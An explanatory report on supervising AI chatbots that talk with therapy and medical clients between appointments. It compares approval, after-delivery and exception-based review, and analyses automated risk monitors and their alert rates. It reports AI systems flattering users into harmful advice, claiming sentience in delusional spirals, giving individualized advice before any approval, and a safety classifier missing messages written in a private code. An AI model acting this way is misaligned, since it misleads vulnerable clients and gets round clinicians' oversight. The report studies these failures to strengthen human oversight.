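# Designing asynchronous professional review of AI conversations with clients

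## What asynchronous review is and what it needs to catch

Asynchronous review is a way of supervising an AI system that talks with a professional's clients between appointments. A reviewer reads the conversations after they have taken place. The reviewer may be the treating professional or a member of a team that several professionals share, and the clients may be therapy clients, patients or anyone else who has come to the professional for help. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) reports that clients of the American company Grow Therapy have already held 352,649 conversations with its AI coaching tool. Clients also turn to AI on their own. In an American Psychological Association survey of more than 1,200 psychologists, 35 percent had patients who used AI as an auxiliary therapist, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say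 their patients use AI*. Asynchronous review covers only the conversations that the professional can open afterwards.

As an illustration, a therapist with 30 clients, each of whom has three conversations of about 1,500 words a week with the AI, would have 90 conversations, or 135,000 words, to review each week. Reading them all at 240 words a minute would take about 9.4 hours. That speed is realistic, since Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. The therapist would therefore need more than a working day each week just to read the conversations, before looking up what a client said last month, deciding whether anything is wrong, or phoning anyone.

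### Reading later and watching live

The alternative is live supervision, in which a professional watches the conversation as it happens. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tried this at a Boston primary care clinic, where 100 patients chatted with AMIE, a diagnostic AI from Google, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched every chat over a shared screen, with instructions to interrupt if there was an immediate concern about harm to the patient or someone else, serious distress over the exchange with the AI, a potential for clinical harm, or a request from the patient to stop. No physician had to stop a chat. The supervising physician then stayed on the call to clear up errors. The study also had an asynchronous reader, since the doctor who saw the patient at the appointment received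 the transcript and a summary beforehand.

A professional who watches a conversation live can interrupt it, but must stay with that one conversation for as long as it lasts. A therapist with 30 clients cannot do this, because clients choose their own hours, and watching them stop to think and type takes longer than reading what they wrote. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposed "asynchronous oversight" partly to avoid this demand on professionals' time. Asynchronous review leaves a gap between when a client writes something and when a professional sees it, and much of the design work is deciding how long that gap may be, and for which messages.

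Designers can choose from three basic arrangements. Under approval before delivery, the client receives the AI's advice only after a reviewer releases it. Under review after delivery, the client receives the AI's messages at once, and a reviewer reads every message within a set time. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) studied a French medical chat service where that limit is 15 minutes per message. Under review by exception, the reviewer reads only conversations that trigger an alert or are chosen as part of a sample.

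An automated system, called a monitor, scans conversations and raises alerts about some of them. An alert is actionable if it requires someone to act within a stated time. Conversations that raise no alert can still reach a person through a random audit, in which a reviewer reads a random sample of them.

### Four things to catch

A client may be in danger in one of those 90 conversations. Suppose one of the 30 clients writes late on Saturday that he means to kill himself, and his next appointment is on Thursday. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) classes this as an acute crisis, along with threats to harm other people and severe decompensation, a rapid breakdown of mental functioning. Monday morning may be too late for the therapist to read the message. Later review cannot handle this case alone, so a response has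 to come during the conversation or within minutes of it.

The AI may also have written something wrong or outside its role. It might tell a client that a common painkiller is safe with her other medication when it isn't, or it might begin to act as the therapist. The coach that Scult and colleagues describe has instructions not to offer diagnostic impressions, recommend medication, adjust the treatment plan or guide a client through trauma, so doing any of these is an error for the coach even if a good therapist might have done the same. Some errors are hard to spot because they are pleasant to read. In a mock conversation from the same team's tests, a client complains about a friend with bipolar disorder, and the coach agrees a little more at each turn until it suggests that the client distance themselves from the friend. This excessive agreement with the user is called sycophancy. How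 quickly the reviewer has to act depends on the error. The painkiller advice needs correcting the same day, but the sycophancy can probably wait until the next session, though it may recur with other clients until someone changes the system.

Review also needs to catch slow change. A client mentions in early March that she is sleeping badly. Two weeks later she has skipped choir practice, and by April she has stopped answering her sister's calls. None of these is alarming by itself. *A Risk Ontology for Evaluating AI-Powered Psychotherapy Virtual Agents* (2025) gives the example of motivation that falls over several sessions, which could mean that the client is about to drop out of treatment. The reviewer doesn't need to see such a pattern by a particular hour, and a week's delay will often do little harm, but a delay of months is more likely to do harm.

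Some questions should be answered only by the professional. For example, a client who feels better might ask the AI whether she can stop the exposure exercises her therapist set. Vedadi and colleagues set the limit at "individualized medical advice", which they define as a diagnosis fitted to the person's own situation or a recommendation (a treatment, medication, test, referral or lifestyle change) fitted to the person's own needs. Under that definition, the AI could explain in general terms what exposure exercises are for, but it could not tell this client that she may stop. She can usually wait until the next working day for an answer, provided the AI tells her that the question has gone to her therapist. If the AI answers it instead, the reviewer has to deal with an out-of-role statement as well as the client's question.

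The law partly determines where that line runs. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* prohibits a licensed professional from letting AI generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans unless the professional reviews and approves them. It also prohibits the professional from letting AI interact with clients in any form of therapeutic communication, a term that includes emotional support and reassurance in response to distress. A therapist in Illinois therefore could not lawfully run most of what the example describes, even if they read the transcripts carefully.

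### Urgency and visibility

A suicidal statement is urgent and often plain in a single message. The question about the exposure exercises is just as plain but much less urgent. Slow change has no fixed deadline and can't be seen in any one message. A factual error about medication may sit in one sentence, but only a reader who knows the client's prescriptions will recognize it. A monitor that judges each message separately will therefore detect some of these problems well and others badly.

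The best evidence on how much the spread of signs matters comes from an experiment by Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*. They worked with three experienced community mental health support workers to write nine scenarios around the same everyday conversation, full of requests such as what to cook with pasta and an egg. Each scenario added five cues of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, which were meant to be worrying together but not to amount to a crisis individually. One version put all five cues in the 21st message, and the other spread them across the conversation. The support workers had set the standard for a good reply beforehand.

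Across more than 7,400 conversations, four of the six models (GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick) met the standard 26 to 59 percent of the time when the cues came together and only 3 to 6 percent when they were scattered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 dropped much less, from 68–97 percent to 59–87 percent. The models were tested as assistants replying to users, and a dedicated monitor instructed to look for risk might do better. But the models had the whole conversation. A monitor that receives one message at a time has less information, and one that receives only a single conversation cannot connect what a client said in March with what they said in April.

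People have the same trouble when they consider incidents one by one. Peart and colleagues cite a Home Office analysis of domestic homicide reviews. In six cases, practitioners said they might have judged the risk differently if they had considered the earlier risk assessments together.

A warning sign that appears in most messages tells a reviewer very little about when a conversation got worse. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, all of whom showed signs of delusional thinking in their logs. More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages contained markers of sycophancy, so an alert for sycophancy would have gone off almost continuously. The course of the exchange was more informative, since declarations of romantic interest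 and messages in which the chatbot described itself as sentient were much more common in longer conversations. Because the participants came forward after being harmed, the study cannot measure how common delusional spirals are. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test built from the transcripts of 18 such users, found that contemporary chatbots still behave in ways characteristic of these spirals.

A monitor that reads messages in isolation can also miss danger. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of Ash, a mental health chatbot, who had explained a private code of shapes, symbols and colours, in which red meant being about to act. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier did not react, although anyone who had read the explanation would have understood the messages.

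### How often an alert is right

Four numbers describe a monitor at work. Sensitivity is the share of truly concerning conversations that it flags. Specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it leaves unflagged. Prevalence is the share of all conversations that are truly concerning, and it depends on the clients and on what counts as concerning, whatever the monitor does. Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of alerts that turn out to be truly concerning. This last number matters most to the person who has to open the alerts. It follows from the other three by Bayes' theorem, as the derivation in *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* sets out:

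$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sens} \times \text{prev}}{\text{sens} \times \text{prev} + (1 - \text{spec}) \times (1 - \text{prev})}$$

The numerator is the share of all conversations that are concerning and raise an alert. The denominator adds the share that are harmless but still raise one.

Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, report a study in which clinicians read 600 conversations drawn at random from 20,000. The clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six, a prevalence of 1 percent. A language model acting as monitor had flagged all six, a sensitivity of 100 percent, and had wrongly flagged five of the other 594, a specificity of 99.2 percent. The formula puts the share of correct alerts at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0084 × 0.99), or about 0.545, which matches the direct count of six out of 11. The monitor did very well on both measures, yet nearly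 half its alerts were false. Because there were only six cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from 54 to 100 percent, so the data do not rule out that the monitor misses close to half of such conversations.

Among clients for whom one conversation in 1,000 is concerning, the same monitor's PPV drops to about 11 percent, meaning roughly one alert in nine is correct. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* states that sensitivity and specificity can be treated as stable for practical purposes, while PPV falls as the condition gets rarer. That stability holds for one kind of case at a time, so a sensitivity measured on suicidal thoughts and self-injury doesn't show how often the same monitor would notice a client withdrawing over two months.

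With the first set of figures, the therapist with 90 conversations a week would get about one correct alert a week and slightly less than one false one. Even a correct alert may not be actionable. In all six confirmed cases, Ash had already given the user crisis resources, and PPV does not measure whether a therapist would have had anything further to do.

### Three terms about people and oversight

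Numbers like these matter because people can become slower to respond to alerts, or stop responding, after many that needed no action. This is called alarm fatigue or alert fatigue. *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes busy workers who become desensitized and ignore critical warnings along with trivial ones.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without checking it enough. A therapist shows it when they skim a conversation because the monitor marked it as harmless, or approve the AI's draft reply because it reads well.

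In AI safety research, scalable oversight means methods of supervising AI when people cannot check all of its output. The therapist with 9.4 hours of reading a week has this problem on a small scale. In one such method, a second AI scores every conversation, and the therapist reads those with the worst scores and a few others chosen at random.

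## Approving messages before delivery or reading them afterwards

The ways of arranging review differ mainly in what a client may have read and acted on before a professional looks. They also differ in when the professional has to work. Live supervision and approval need someone available while the client is writing, whereas reading afterwards can be done at any time in the week. Three studies from 2024 and 2025 had an AI talk with real clients under close supervision. Together they give a fair idea of what such supervision catches and how much work it takes, although none of them compared different ways of arranging review.

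### Watching each chat live

In the Boston study of AMIE, seven internists shared the supervision of 100 chats between April and November 2025. They stopped none of the chats, but Brodeur and colleagues list three occasions when a supervisor spoke to the patient during a chat or at its end. In one, the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, and there was none. In another, the supervisor explained when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the supervisor corrected the date of a past operation that AMIE had placed in the future.

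The wrong date could have been left until the appointment, but leaving the two remarks about emergencies that long would have been unsafe because the appointment was up to five days away.

Zero stops in 100 chats is weaker evidence than it sounds. If 3% of chats called for a stop, about one in 20 runs of 100 chats would still have none. The patients were also fairly low-risk, because the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint concerned mental health, and clinic staff had already screened out emergencies. Patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which Brodeur and colleagues think probably kept some of them from challenging AMIE with things they had read online.

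Supervising physicians often had to talk patients through microphone and screen-sharing permissions before the chat began, and patients needed a laptop or desktop computer. Older patients tended to have longer chats because they typed slowly and had more medications to list. Brodeur and colleagues call the method resource intensive and defend it as a gold standard for safety oversight, which seems right for a first trial.

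The study also shows that reading afterwards can fail because clinicians don't get the chance to do it. The clinician who saw the patient was supposed to read the transcript or its summary before the appointment. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 patients who came to their appointments, and in 16 of the 60 (27 percent) they reported having had no chance to read either. Surveys are missing for the other 38 patients, so the true share could be anywhere from 16 to 55 percent.

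AMIE ran separately from the clinic's record system, and research staff had to store each transcript securely and then email it, which took time. Some clinicians complained that the transcript reached them outside their usual preparation time, so they reviewed the same patient more than once. Clinicians who read the transcript called it helpful in 75 percent of the other 44 surveys, and in 57 percent they thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did at the appointment.

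### Holding messages back for approval

If a professional must approve each message before delivery, an error in the AI's draft reaches the client only if the reviewer lets it through. But waiting for approval can also harm clients, especially one who writes in distress at 11 p.m. and gets no reply until morning.

How long clients wait depends on how much the reviewer has to approve. The French trial of the medical chat agent Mo gives a rough idea of the delay when a reviewer approves every reply, because patients in its comparison group chatted only with doctors. Lizée and colleagues found that those doctors took a median of 4.8 minutes to respond, against 0.2 minutes in the group that could use Mo. A reviewer with a finished draft would save the time the doctors spent writing, but would still have to notice the draft, read the earlier messages and decide whether to approve it. Patients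 in the doctor-only group also replied more slowly, taking a median of 2.8 minutes instead of 1.1.

Those doctors were also on duty for the chat service, whereas a therapist in private practice is usually with another client or asleep when a message arrives. If each of the 90 weekly conversations in the earlier example contained ten AI replies, the therapist would have to approve 900 messages a week, with a client waiting for each one. Scult and colleagues object that approving every response would take away much of the benefit of support between sessions, which seems right given these numbers.

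Professionals have less to approve if the system holds back only its advice. g-AMIE, the version of AMIE that Vedadi's team tested, takes the patient's history without supervision and then ends the conversation. A physician reviews its proposed diagnosis and plan and decides what the patient will receive, so each consultation needs one approval. In the team's simulated consultations, however, g-AMIE gave some individualized advice in the chat before any physician had approved it. Brodeur and colleagues describe a similar division in virtual urgent care, where clinicians review the transcripts and patients get prescriptions only after a physician's review.

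The therapist would hold back the AI's answer when the client asks whether she can stop her exposure exercises, but let the AI carry on with the rest of the conversation.

### Reading within 15 minutes

Mo belongs to Alan, a French health insurer that runs a medical chat service for its members. The trial ran for three weeks in September and October 2024, so the language models it used are now two years old, but its review procedure is still one of the most detailed described for an AI talking with real patients.

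When a patient opened a chat, Mo, the AI, restated the problem and let the patient choose between starting with it and waiting for a doctor. If the patient chose Mo, its answers appeared at once. A general practitioner assigned to the conversation then had 15 minutes to rate each message with one of four icons, the last of which hid the message from the patient. A doctor who hid a message had to take over the conversation, and Mo could not return to it. Once the exchange with Mo had ended, the doctor read the whole conversation, rated it and wrote to the patient to confirm, correct or add to the advice. This last step was compulsory even if nothing had gone wrong.

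Lizée and colleagues randomly selected about half of 926 eligible cases to be offered Mo, and 298 patients completed a conversation with it. Doctors rated 95 percent of these conversations good or excellent. They rated 45 of 1,265 individual messages poor and hid three. About 5 percent of the conversations contained an inaccuracy, which the doctor judged potentially dangerous in one conversation. Patients offered Mo were slightly more satisfied than the others (4.58 against 4.42 out of five), but only a fifth of the eligible conversations received a satisfaction rating.

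These ratings came from the doctors who were supervising the conversations, on a service run by the company that paid for the study. The ratings reflect the errors that the doctors noticed, so a message containing an error they overlooked would have been counted as good.

The 15-minute limit also protects patients less than it seems to. If Mo answered in 0.2 minutes and the patient replied in 1.1, an exchange took a little over a minute. Mo sent about four messages per completed conversation, so a typical conversation could be over within five or six minutes. A patient could therefore have read all of Mo's advice before a doctor rated the first message, and hiding a message at that point would only remove advice the patient had already seen. Lizée and colleagues report that the three hidden messages caused no harm. Much of the protection must have come from the compulsory final message, in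 which a doctor could say that the advice was wrong, and from the doctors' ability to contact patients directly in urgent cases.

A doctor had to read each conversation in full once, make about four ratings and write at least one message. That is a lot of work for a short chat, and Lizée and colleagues leave the effect on physicians' workload to later research. Alan says its medical chat team had 18 doctors, who had been with the company for more than two years on average. Solo practitioners, who have no such team, could meet a 15-minute limit only by sharing the duty with others.

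Alan had about 700,000 members at the time of the trial and counted more than a million by April 2026. *Researching AI products* (Villeronce, 2025) describes Mo as a companion that guides members to the right service, and reports that it drives 30 percent of the company's teleconsultation traffic. *French upstart Alan wants to bring more AI to Canada's health insurance* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that the company was recruiting doctors in Canada and preparing to launch AI products there in July 2026.

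Alan now advertises a medical assistant that gives instant answers 24 hours a day, and still cites more than 95 percent good or excellent ratings from doctors. In the trial, Mo worked only from 9 a.m. to 11 p.m., and doctors staffed the chat from 7 a.m. to midnight. To keep the 15-minute limit around the clock, Alan would need doctors on duty all night. The advertisement mentions no time limit for review, so the trial's results shouldn't be taken as evidence about the current service.

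### Reading everything, with more time

The trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth, had supervision closer to what a therapist would need. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and gave 106 of them the chatbot, with daily prompts for four weeks and optional use for four more. According to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, Therabot's replies went out immediately, trained staff checked all of them afterwards, and someone contacted the participant if a reply had been inappropriate.

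According to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, staff intervened 28 times, 15 of them after safety concerns such as expressions of suicidal thoughts and 13 to correct inappropriate replies, for instance when Therabot had given medical advice. A procedure that graded only the AI's replies could have missed the 15 safety cases, which arose from what participants had written, because a reply can be acceptable even when the person receiving it needs a phone call.

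The staff read a great deal for those 28 interventions. The 95 percent of participants who used Therabot sent an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 26,000 altogether. If each message got one reply, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. Participants spent an average of 6.2 hours with the chatbot, so watching them live would have taken more than 600 hours. Reading all the messages and replies at normal speed would take about 180 hours, or more than six hours per intervention, if each message and its reply totaled 100 words.

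It is less clear who did this reading. A scoping review, *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, says clinicians did it and ranks the arrangement as the most rigorous human oversight among the chatbots it covers. MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety* reports that Jacobson personally monitored all the messages, with the participants' consent, and adds that this would be hard to scale. Neither the National Elf Service nor the Dartmouth centre mentions a deadline for the checks. For the 15 safety concerns, it matters a good deal whether staff read the messages within the hour or the next morning.

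Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that Therabot is still in beta testing, with several trials in clinical settings finishing or about to start. Therabot's developers continue to argue that such systems can be dangerous to users in a crisis without a clinician's oversight.

Other researchers have waited longer to review conversations. In *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging*, staff checked the conversations two or three times a week for anything alarming the chatbot had written. The consent form told participants that staff would monitor their conversations twice a week, so they had no reason to think anyone was reading in real time. On that schedule, a harmful suggestion could go unnoticed by staff for three or four days. That delay may be tolerable for people discussing nicotine cravings, but it would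 not be for participants in the Therabot trial.

### Reading only selected conversations

Under review by exception, most conversations never reach a person. When the monitor flags a conversation, the client waits until the alert reaches someone. A problem the monitor misses can go unnoticed indefinitely, unless the conversation is included in a random sample or the client brings it up.

Reviewing only the conversations that trigger an alert is attractive because it requires little reading. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* reports a pilot of a chatbot for depression and anxiety in which 8 percent of participants triggered at least one alert. A clinician promptly reviewed every alert and found none that met the study's threshold for phoning the participant. But the pilot excluded people with suicidal thinking, and a therapist cannot exclude the clients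 most at risk. The pilot's investigators warn that the workload could be different if people with suicidal thinking were included.

Grow Therapy also reviews by exception. Its safety system pauses a conversation and notifies the therapist when it detects serious risk, and staff clinicians read a selected subset of the rest. Even this much monitoring is unusual, since most chatbot studies in the scoping review reported no human monitoring during use.

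### Could therapists simply read everything?

Scult and colleagues argue that human review of every AI output is not feasible at the scale that mental health care needs. They report that Grow Therapy's clients held 352,649 conversations in about ten months, or around 1,160 a day. If each conversation were 1,500 words long, reading them all would take about 122 hours a day. A central team would need about 20 people reading for six hours every day, including weekends, which would be expensive and tedious.

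However, the company has more than 25,000 therapists, and over half of them have at least one client who uses the tool. Spread over 12,500 therapists, the same conversations come to 28 each in ten months, or about one every 11 days. A therapist would need a little over six minutes to read one and about three hours to read all 28.

The workload can differ widely from this average. Some clients use a chatbot far more than others. The busiest participant in the Therabot trial sent 1,557 messages, six times the mean, while another sent one. Use of the coaching tool may also have grown over the ten months, which would make the current load higher than the average. The therapist with 90 conversations a week has about 140 times the average load and could not keep up.

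Few therapists can be in that position, though. Suppose a therapist could reasonably spend at most an hour a week reading, which is enough for nine or ten conversations. Only a therapist with more than 410 conversations over the whole period would exceed that limit. Even if a small group had accounted for every conversation on the platform, at most about 860 therapists, or 7 percent of the 12,500, could have had that many. If conversations are twice as long as assumed here, the ceiling rises to 14 percent, so the large majority could still have read everything in an hour a week.

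So the claim holds for approving every reply, because the therapist has to be available whenever the client writes. Even one conversation every 11 days is a problem if it takes place at midnight and each answer has to wait for the therapist. The claim also holds for therapists whose clients use the tool heavily. It isn't obviously true of reading conversations afterwards, at least for a therapist with an average load, and Scult and colleagues' figures don't rule out making that the default. Grow Therapy already lets therapists open their clients' conversations, but the paper doesn't report how often they do.

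Scult and colleagues also argue, from research on vigilance, that people who watch for rare errors stop noticing them. This applies better to a team that reads hundreds of strangers' conversations than to a therapist who reads three a month from people she knows. She would more likely have the same difficulty as the Boston clinicians, who had a single transcript to read before a scheduled appointment and in at least 16 cases didn't get to it. An hour allotted for reading also has to be paid for and scheduled.

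### Sorting content by arrangement

Professionals should approve some AI messages before delivery and read others afterwards, depending on whether the law reserves the decision being discussed to a professional, how soon the message could cause harm, and whether anyone could undo that harm.

The law comes first because it can settle the choice by itself. In *Intelligence artificielle en santé* (2026), the Haute Autorité de Santé, France's health authority, tells the public that only health professionals, not AI tools, can make a diagnosis. Under such a rule, an AI may collect symptoms but must leave the diagnosis to a professional. The Illinois act is stricter about therapy. Under it, an AI's therapeutic communication with clients would be unlawful even if a professional approved each message.

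Where the law leaves a choice, timing decides. Reading afterwards protects a client only if someone reads the message and reaches the client before harm occurs that nobody can undo. Let $r$ be the longest time before a reviewer reads the message, $c$ the time it takes to contact the client and put things right, and $h$ the shortest plausible time from the message to irreversible harm. Review after delivery is good enough if

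$$r + c < h$$

$r$ was 15 minutes for Mo and three or four days in the smoking study, and it is seven days for a therapist who reads the messages before each weekly session. The client who asks whether a painkiller is safe with her other medication may swallow it within minutes of the answer and may not pick up the phone, so even Mo's doctors could be too late. That answer needs approval before delivery. The coach's suggestion that a client distance themselves from a friend will usually take days or weeks to do damage, so review after delivery is enough. If a mistake would be easy to undo whenever someone found it, review by exception is enough.

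The inequality covers harm from the AI's words. If a client writes that he means to kill himself, holding the reply for approval would only add to the delay. He needs an immediate response in wording that professionals approved in advance, and an urgent alert to someone on duty.

| Content | Harm if it goes wrong | Time to harm | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis or change to the treatment plan | Often hard to undo | Days to weeks | Approval before delivery, where the law allows AI to draft it |
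| Whether a drug is safe for this client | May be permanent | Minutes to hours | Approval before delivery |
| Client states an intention to die | Permanent | Minutes to hours | Immediate pre-approved response and urgent alert |
| Opinion about a client's friend or partner | Usually possible to undo | Days to weeks | Review after delivery, before the next session |
| Reminder of an exercise the therapist has set | Easy to undo | Varies | Review by exception |

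This sorting has to happen during the conversation, and the client's stated reason for writing is a poor guide. In the AMIE study, two patients who had booked appointments for one complaint wanted to discuss something else in the chat, related to pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other. The study had tried to keep both subjects away from AMIE. Mo did its own sorting and classed 640 of 1,566 conversations (41 percent) as out of scope because they concerned insurance or administration or showed signs of mental distress. When the system can't tell where a message belongs, it should use the stricter arrangement, and the practice should expect to need staff for many such messages.

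## How a conversation becomes an alert

If the AI's messages reach clients at once, the practice depends on a monitor to find the conversations that can't wait for the next scheduled reading. The monitor takes in some text, looks for certain signals, turns what it finds into a score, and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. Designers have to choose how each step works. If a client writes on Saturday night that he intends to kill himself, a poor choice at any step can mean that nobody notices until the scheduled reading on Thursday.

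### The choices inside a monitor

A monitor can judge one message, a whole conversation or several weeks of conversations. Judging each message as it arrives gives the earliest alert. Judging a conversation after it ends gives the monitor more information, but by then a client in danger may have put the phone away. Some recent monitors avoid this trade-off by judging only the newest message while reading everything before it as context.

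Designers also have to decide which signals should trigger an alert. *Between Help and Harm* sorts messages into six kinds of crisis: suicidal thoughts, self-harm, acute anxiety, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) uses only two risk categories, self-harm and harm to others, and classes everything else as safe, including depression without suicidal thoughts. Neither list covers wrong advice from the AI about a painkiller, or a client's question about stopping her exposure exercises. A practice that wants alerts for these has to define them itself.

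The score may be a probability between 0 and 1 or a count of votes. To audit Ash, for example, Stamatis and colleagues had a language model judge each conversation four times and counted how many runs found suicidal thoughts or self-injury.

Designers can also choose what happens above the threshold. Grow Therapy's system pauses the conversation, notifies the therapist, and shows the client crisis resources. SonderMind (2026), another company with a mental health coach, uses two levels of response, so a worrying message can bring up crisis resources without ending the conversation.

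### Crisis Message Detector 1

The best-documented monitor in daily use with real patients dates from 2022, before most mental health services had language models. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes how Cerebral, an American company that provides mental health care online, built and ran Crisis Message Detector 1. Cerebral's patients were writing to their human care teams, often about appointments or prescriptions. In October 2022 they sent 102,471 messages, about 0.55 percent of which indicated a possible crisis, meaning suicidal or homicidal thoughts, domestic violence or self-injury.

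Each message first went through a filter of 275 words and phrases, such as "hopelessness" and "negative thoughts". If a message contained none of them, the system classed it as harmless and did not check it further. The filter removed 92,676 messages, or 90 percent of the total.

A logistic regression model scored the remaining 9,795. It works from phrases of one to five words. Each phrase has a value $x_i$, which is higher if the phrase is frequent in the message and lower if it is common in all messages, and a weight $b_i$, which the model learned from 1,202 messages that staff had labeled. The score is

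$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots)}}$$

so phrases typical of past crises push $p$ toward 1. Every ten minutes, a script collected the new messages and posted those above the threshold to a channel on Slack, the workplace chat service. A crisis specialist read each post, followed a link to the patient's record if necessary, and pressed a button to mark the alert as appropriate or not.

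Swaminathan and colleagues report a sensitivity of 97.5 percent and a PPV of 66 percent. That works out to about 780 alerts in the month, or 25 a day. The median time from a patient's message to a specialist's triage was between 8 and 13 minutes, depending on the day. Almost all of that time passed before the alert appeared, since specialists usually triaged it within a minute.

Before the system, responses to chat messages took more than nine hours on average. The improvement is probably somewhat smaller than it looks, because a few very slow replies can raise an average a lot without moving the median, and because the later figure leaves out crises the system missed. But these differences are unlikely to explain a drop from hours to minutes.

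### Where to put the threshold

A lower threshold catches more crises and raises more false alerts. How low it should be depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a message has probability $p$ of being a crisis. Ignoring it costs $p \times C_{\text{miss}}$ on average, and raising an alert costs $(1-p) \times C_{\text{false}}$. An alert is therefore worth raising when

$$p \, C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\, C_{\text{false}}, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

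Cerebral's team asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many false alerts they would be willing to review to avoid missing one crisis. After some discussion, they settled on 20. With $C_{\text{miss}}$ at 20 and $C_{\text{false}}$ at 1, the threshold is 1/(1 + 20), so a message should raise an alert if it has more than about a 4.8 percent chance of being a crisis.

Swaminathan and colleagues report using a threshold of 0.01. Under the formula, this would mean that a missed crisis was 99 times as bad as a false alert, but the formula holds only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 5 percent of messages with a score of 0.05 really are crises. The team's scores were not well calibrated. On a test set of earlier messages, the calibration slope was 0.48, where 1 is ideal, so the scores were too extreme, with low scores lower than they should have been. The team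 chose the threshold that gave the lowest total penalty for missed crises and false alerts in its own data, and the poor calibration probably explains why that threshold was below 0.048.

In October the model tended to overestimate the risk instead, because crises made up 32 percent of the messages it was trained on but only 5.4 percent of those that reached it through the filter. The calibration intercept of −1.43 means the real odds of a crisis were, overall, about a quarter of what the scores implied. A practice that reuses a threshold from a pilot or from a vendor's test data could easily have the same problem, so it would need to check the scores against its own clients' messages.

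Sometimes the number of flags a conversation needs before a clinician reads it depends on how much time reviewers have. For the Ash audit, clinicians at first read every conversation that the language model had flagged in at least one of its four runs and that Ash's live monitor had missed. In the September 2025 sample of 10,000 conversations, 276 met these criteria, and 45 of those contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury. There were more false positives than the clinicians could keep up with, so for the December sample, also of 10,000, the team required flags in three of the four runs. Clinicians then had 68 conversations to read and confirmed 35.

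If the two months were otherwise alike, the stricter rule spared the clinicians 198 false positives but missed ten genuine cases, or about 20 false positives avoided for each case missed. Cerebral's staff would have been indifferent between the two rules at exactly that ratio. The ten missed cases may also have been less serious than they sound, because none of the 318 September conversations with only one or two votes was a case in which the user had received no crisis resources.

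### What the 97 percent refers to

Crisis Message Detector 1 has a published specificity of 97.0 percent, which is easy to misread. If it applied to all 102,471 messages, the formula for PPV would give

$$\frac{0.975 \times 0.0055}{0.975 \times 0.0055 + 0.03 \times 0.9945} \approx 0.15$$

and only about 15 percent of alerts would be correct, not 66 percent. The specificity in fact describes only the 9,795 messages that passed the filter. The filter had already disposed of more than 92,000 messages, nearly all of them harmless, and counting those as correct decisions brings the specificity to 99.7 percent. This agrees with the paper's daily figures, which range from 99.4 to 99.9 percent.

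| | Messages that passed the filter | All patient messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 9,795 | 102,471 |
| Crises | 529 | 533 or 557 |
| Crises that raised an alert | 516 | 516 |
| False alerts | About 266 | About 266 |
| Sensitivity | 97.5% | 96.8% or 92.6% |
| Specificity | 97% | 99.7% |
| PPV | 66% | 66% |

The two values for all crises come from an inconsistency in the paper. A table gives 28 crises among the messages that the filter removed, while the text describes only four. The system as a whole caught 96.8 percent of crises if the filter removed four, and 92.6 percent if it removed 28.

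Both could be too high because nobody read the unflagged messages systematically. Swaminathan and colleagues presumed that these messages were harmless unless staff came across a crisis in their ordinary work and reported it. They expected this to be reliable because company policy required staff to report every crisis. But if staff had overlooked or failed to report just one crisis in every 1,000 messages the filter removed, there would be about 93 more misses, and sensitivity would drop to around 80 percent.

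The paper's stated threshold of 0.01 is inconsistent with its October figures. It reports a median score of 0.019 for harmless messages that month. At a threshold of 0.01, more than half of the harmless messages that reached the model should have raised alerts, producing over 4,600 false alerts instead of 266. Either the threshold in use that month was higher than the paper states, or the scores are wrong.

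This also bears on the system's large apparent improvement between tests. Its specificity was only 12 percent on the earlier test set. Swaminathan and colleagues attribute the later rise to easier material, since many of the earlier harmless messages came from patients in the week before a known crisis and were hard to tell from crisis messages. Easier material must be part of the reason, but it couldn't have raised the specificity above 50 percent with a threshold of 0.01.

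How easy the material is to filter matters a good deal for AI conversations with therapy clients. A patient's message to reschedule an appointment won't trigger a filter, but a client who spends half an hour telling an AI about a bad week is likely to use several of the 275 phrases without being in any danger.

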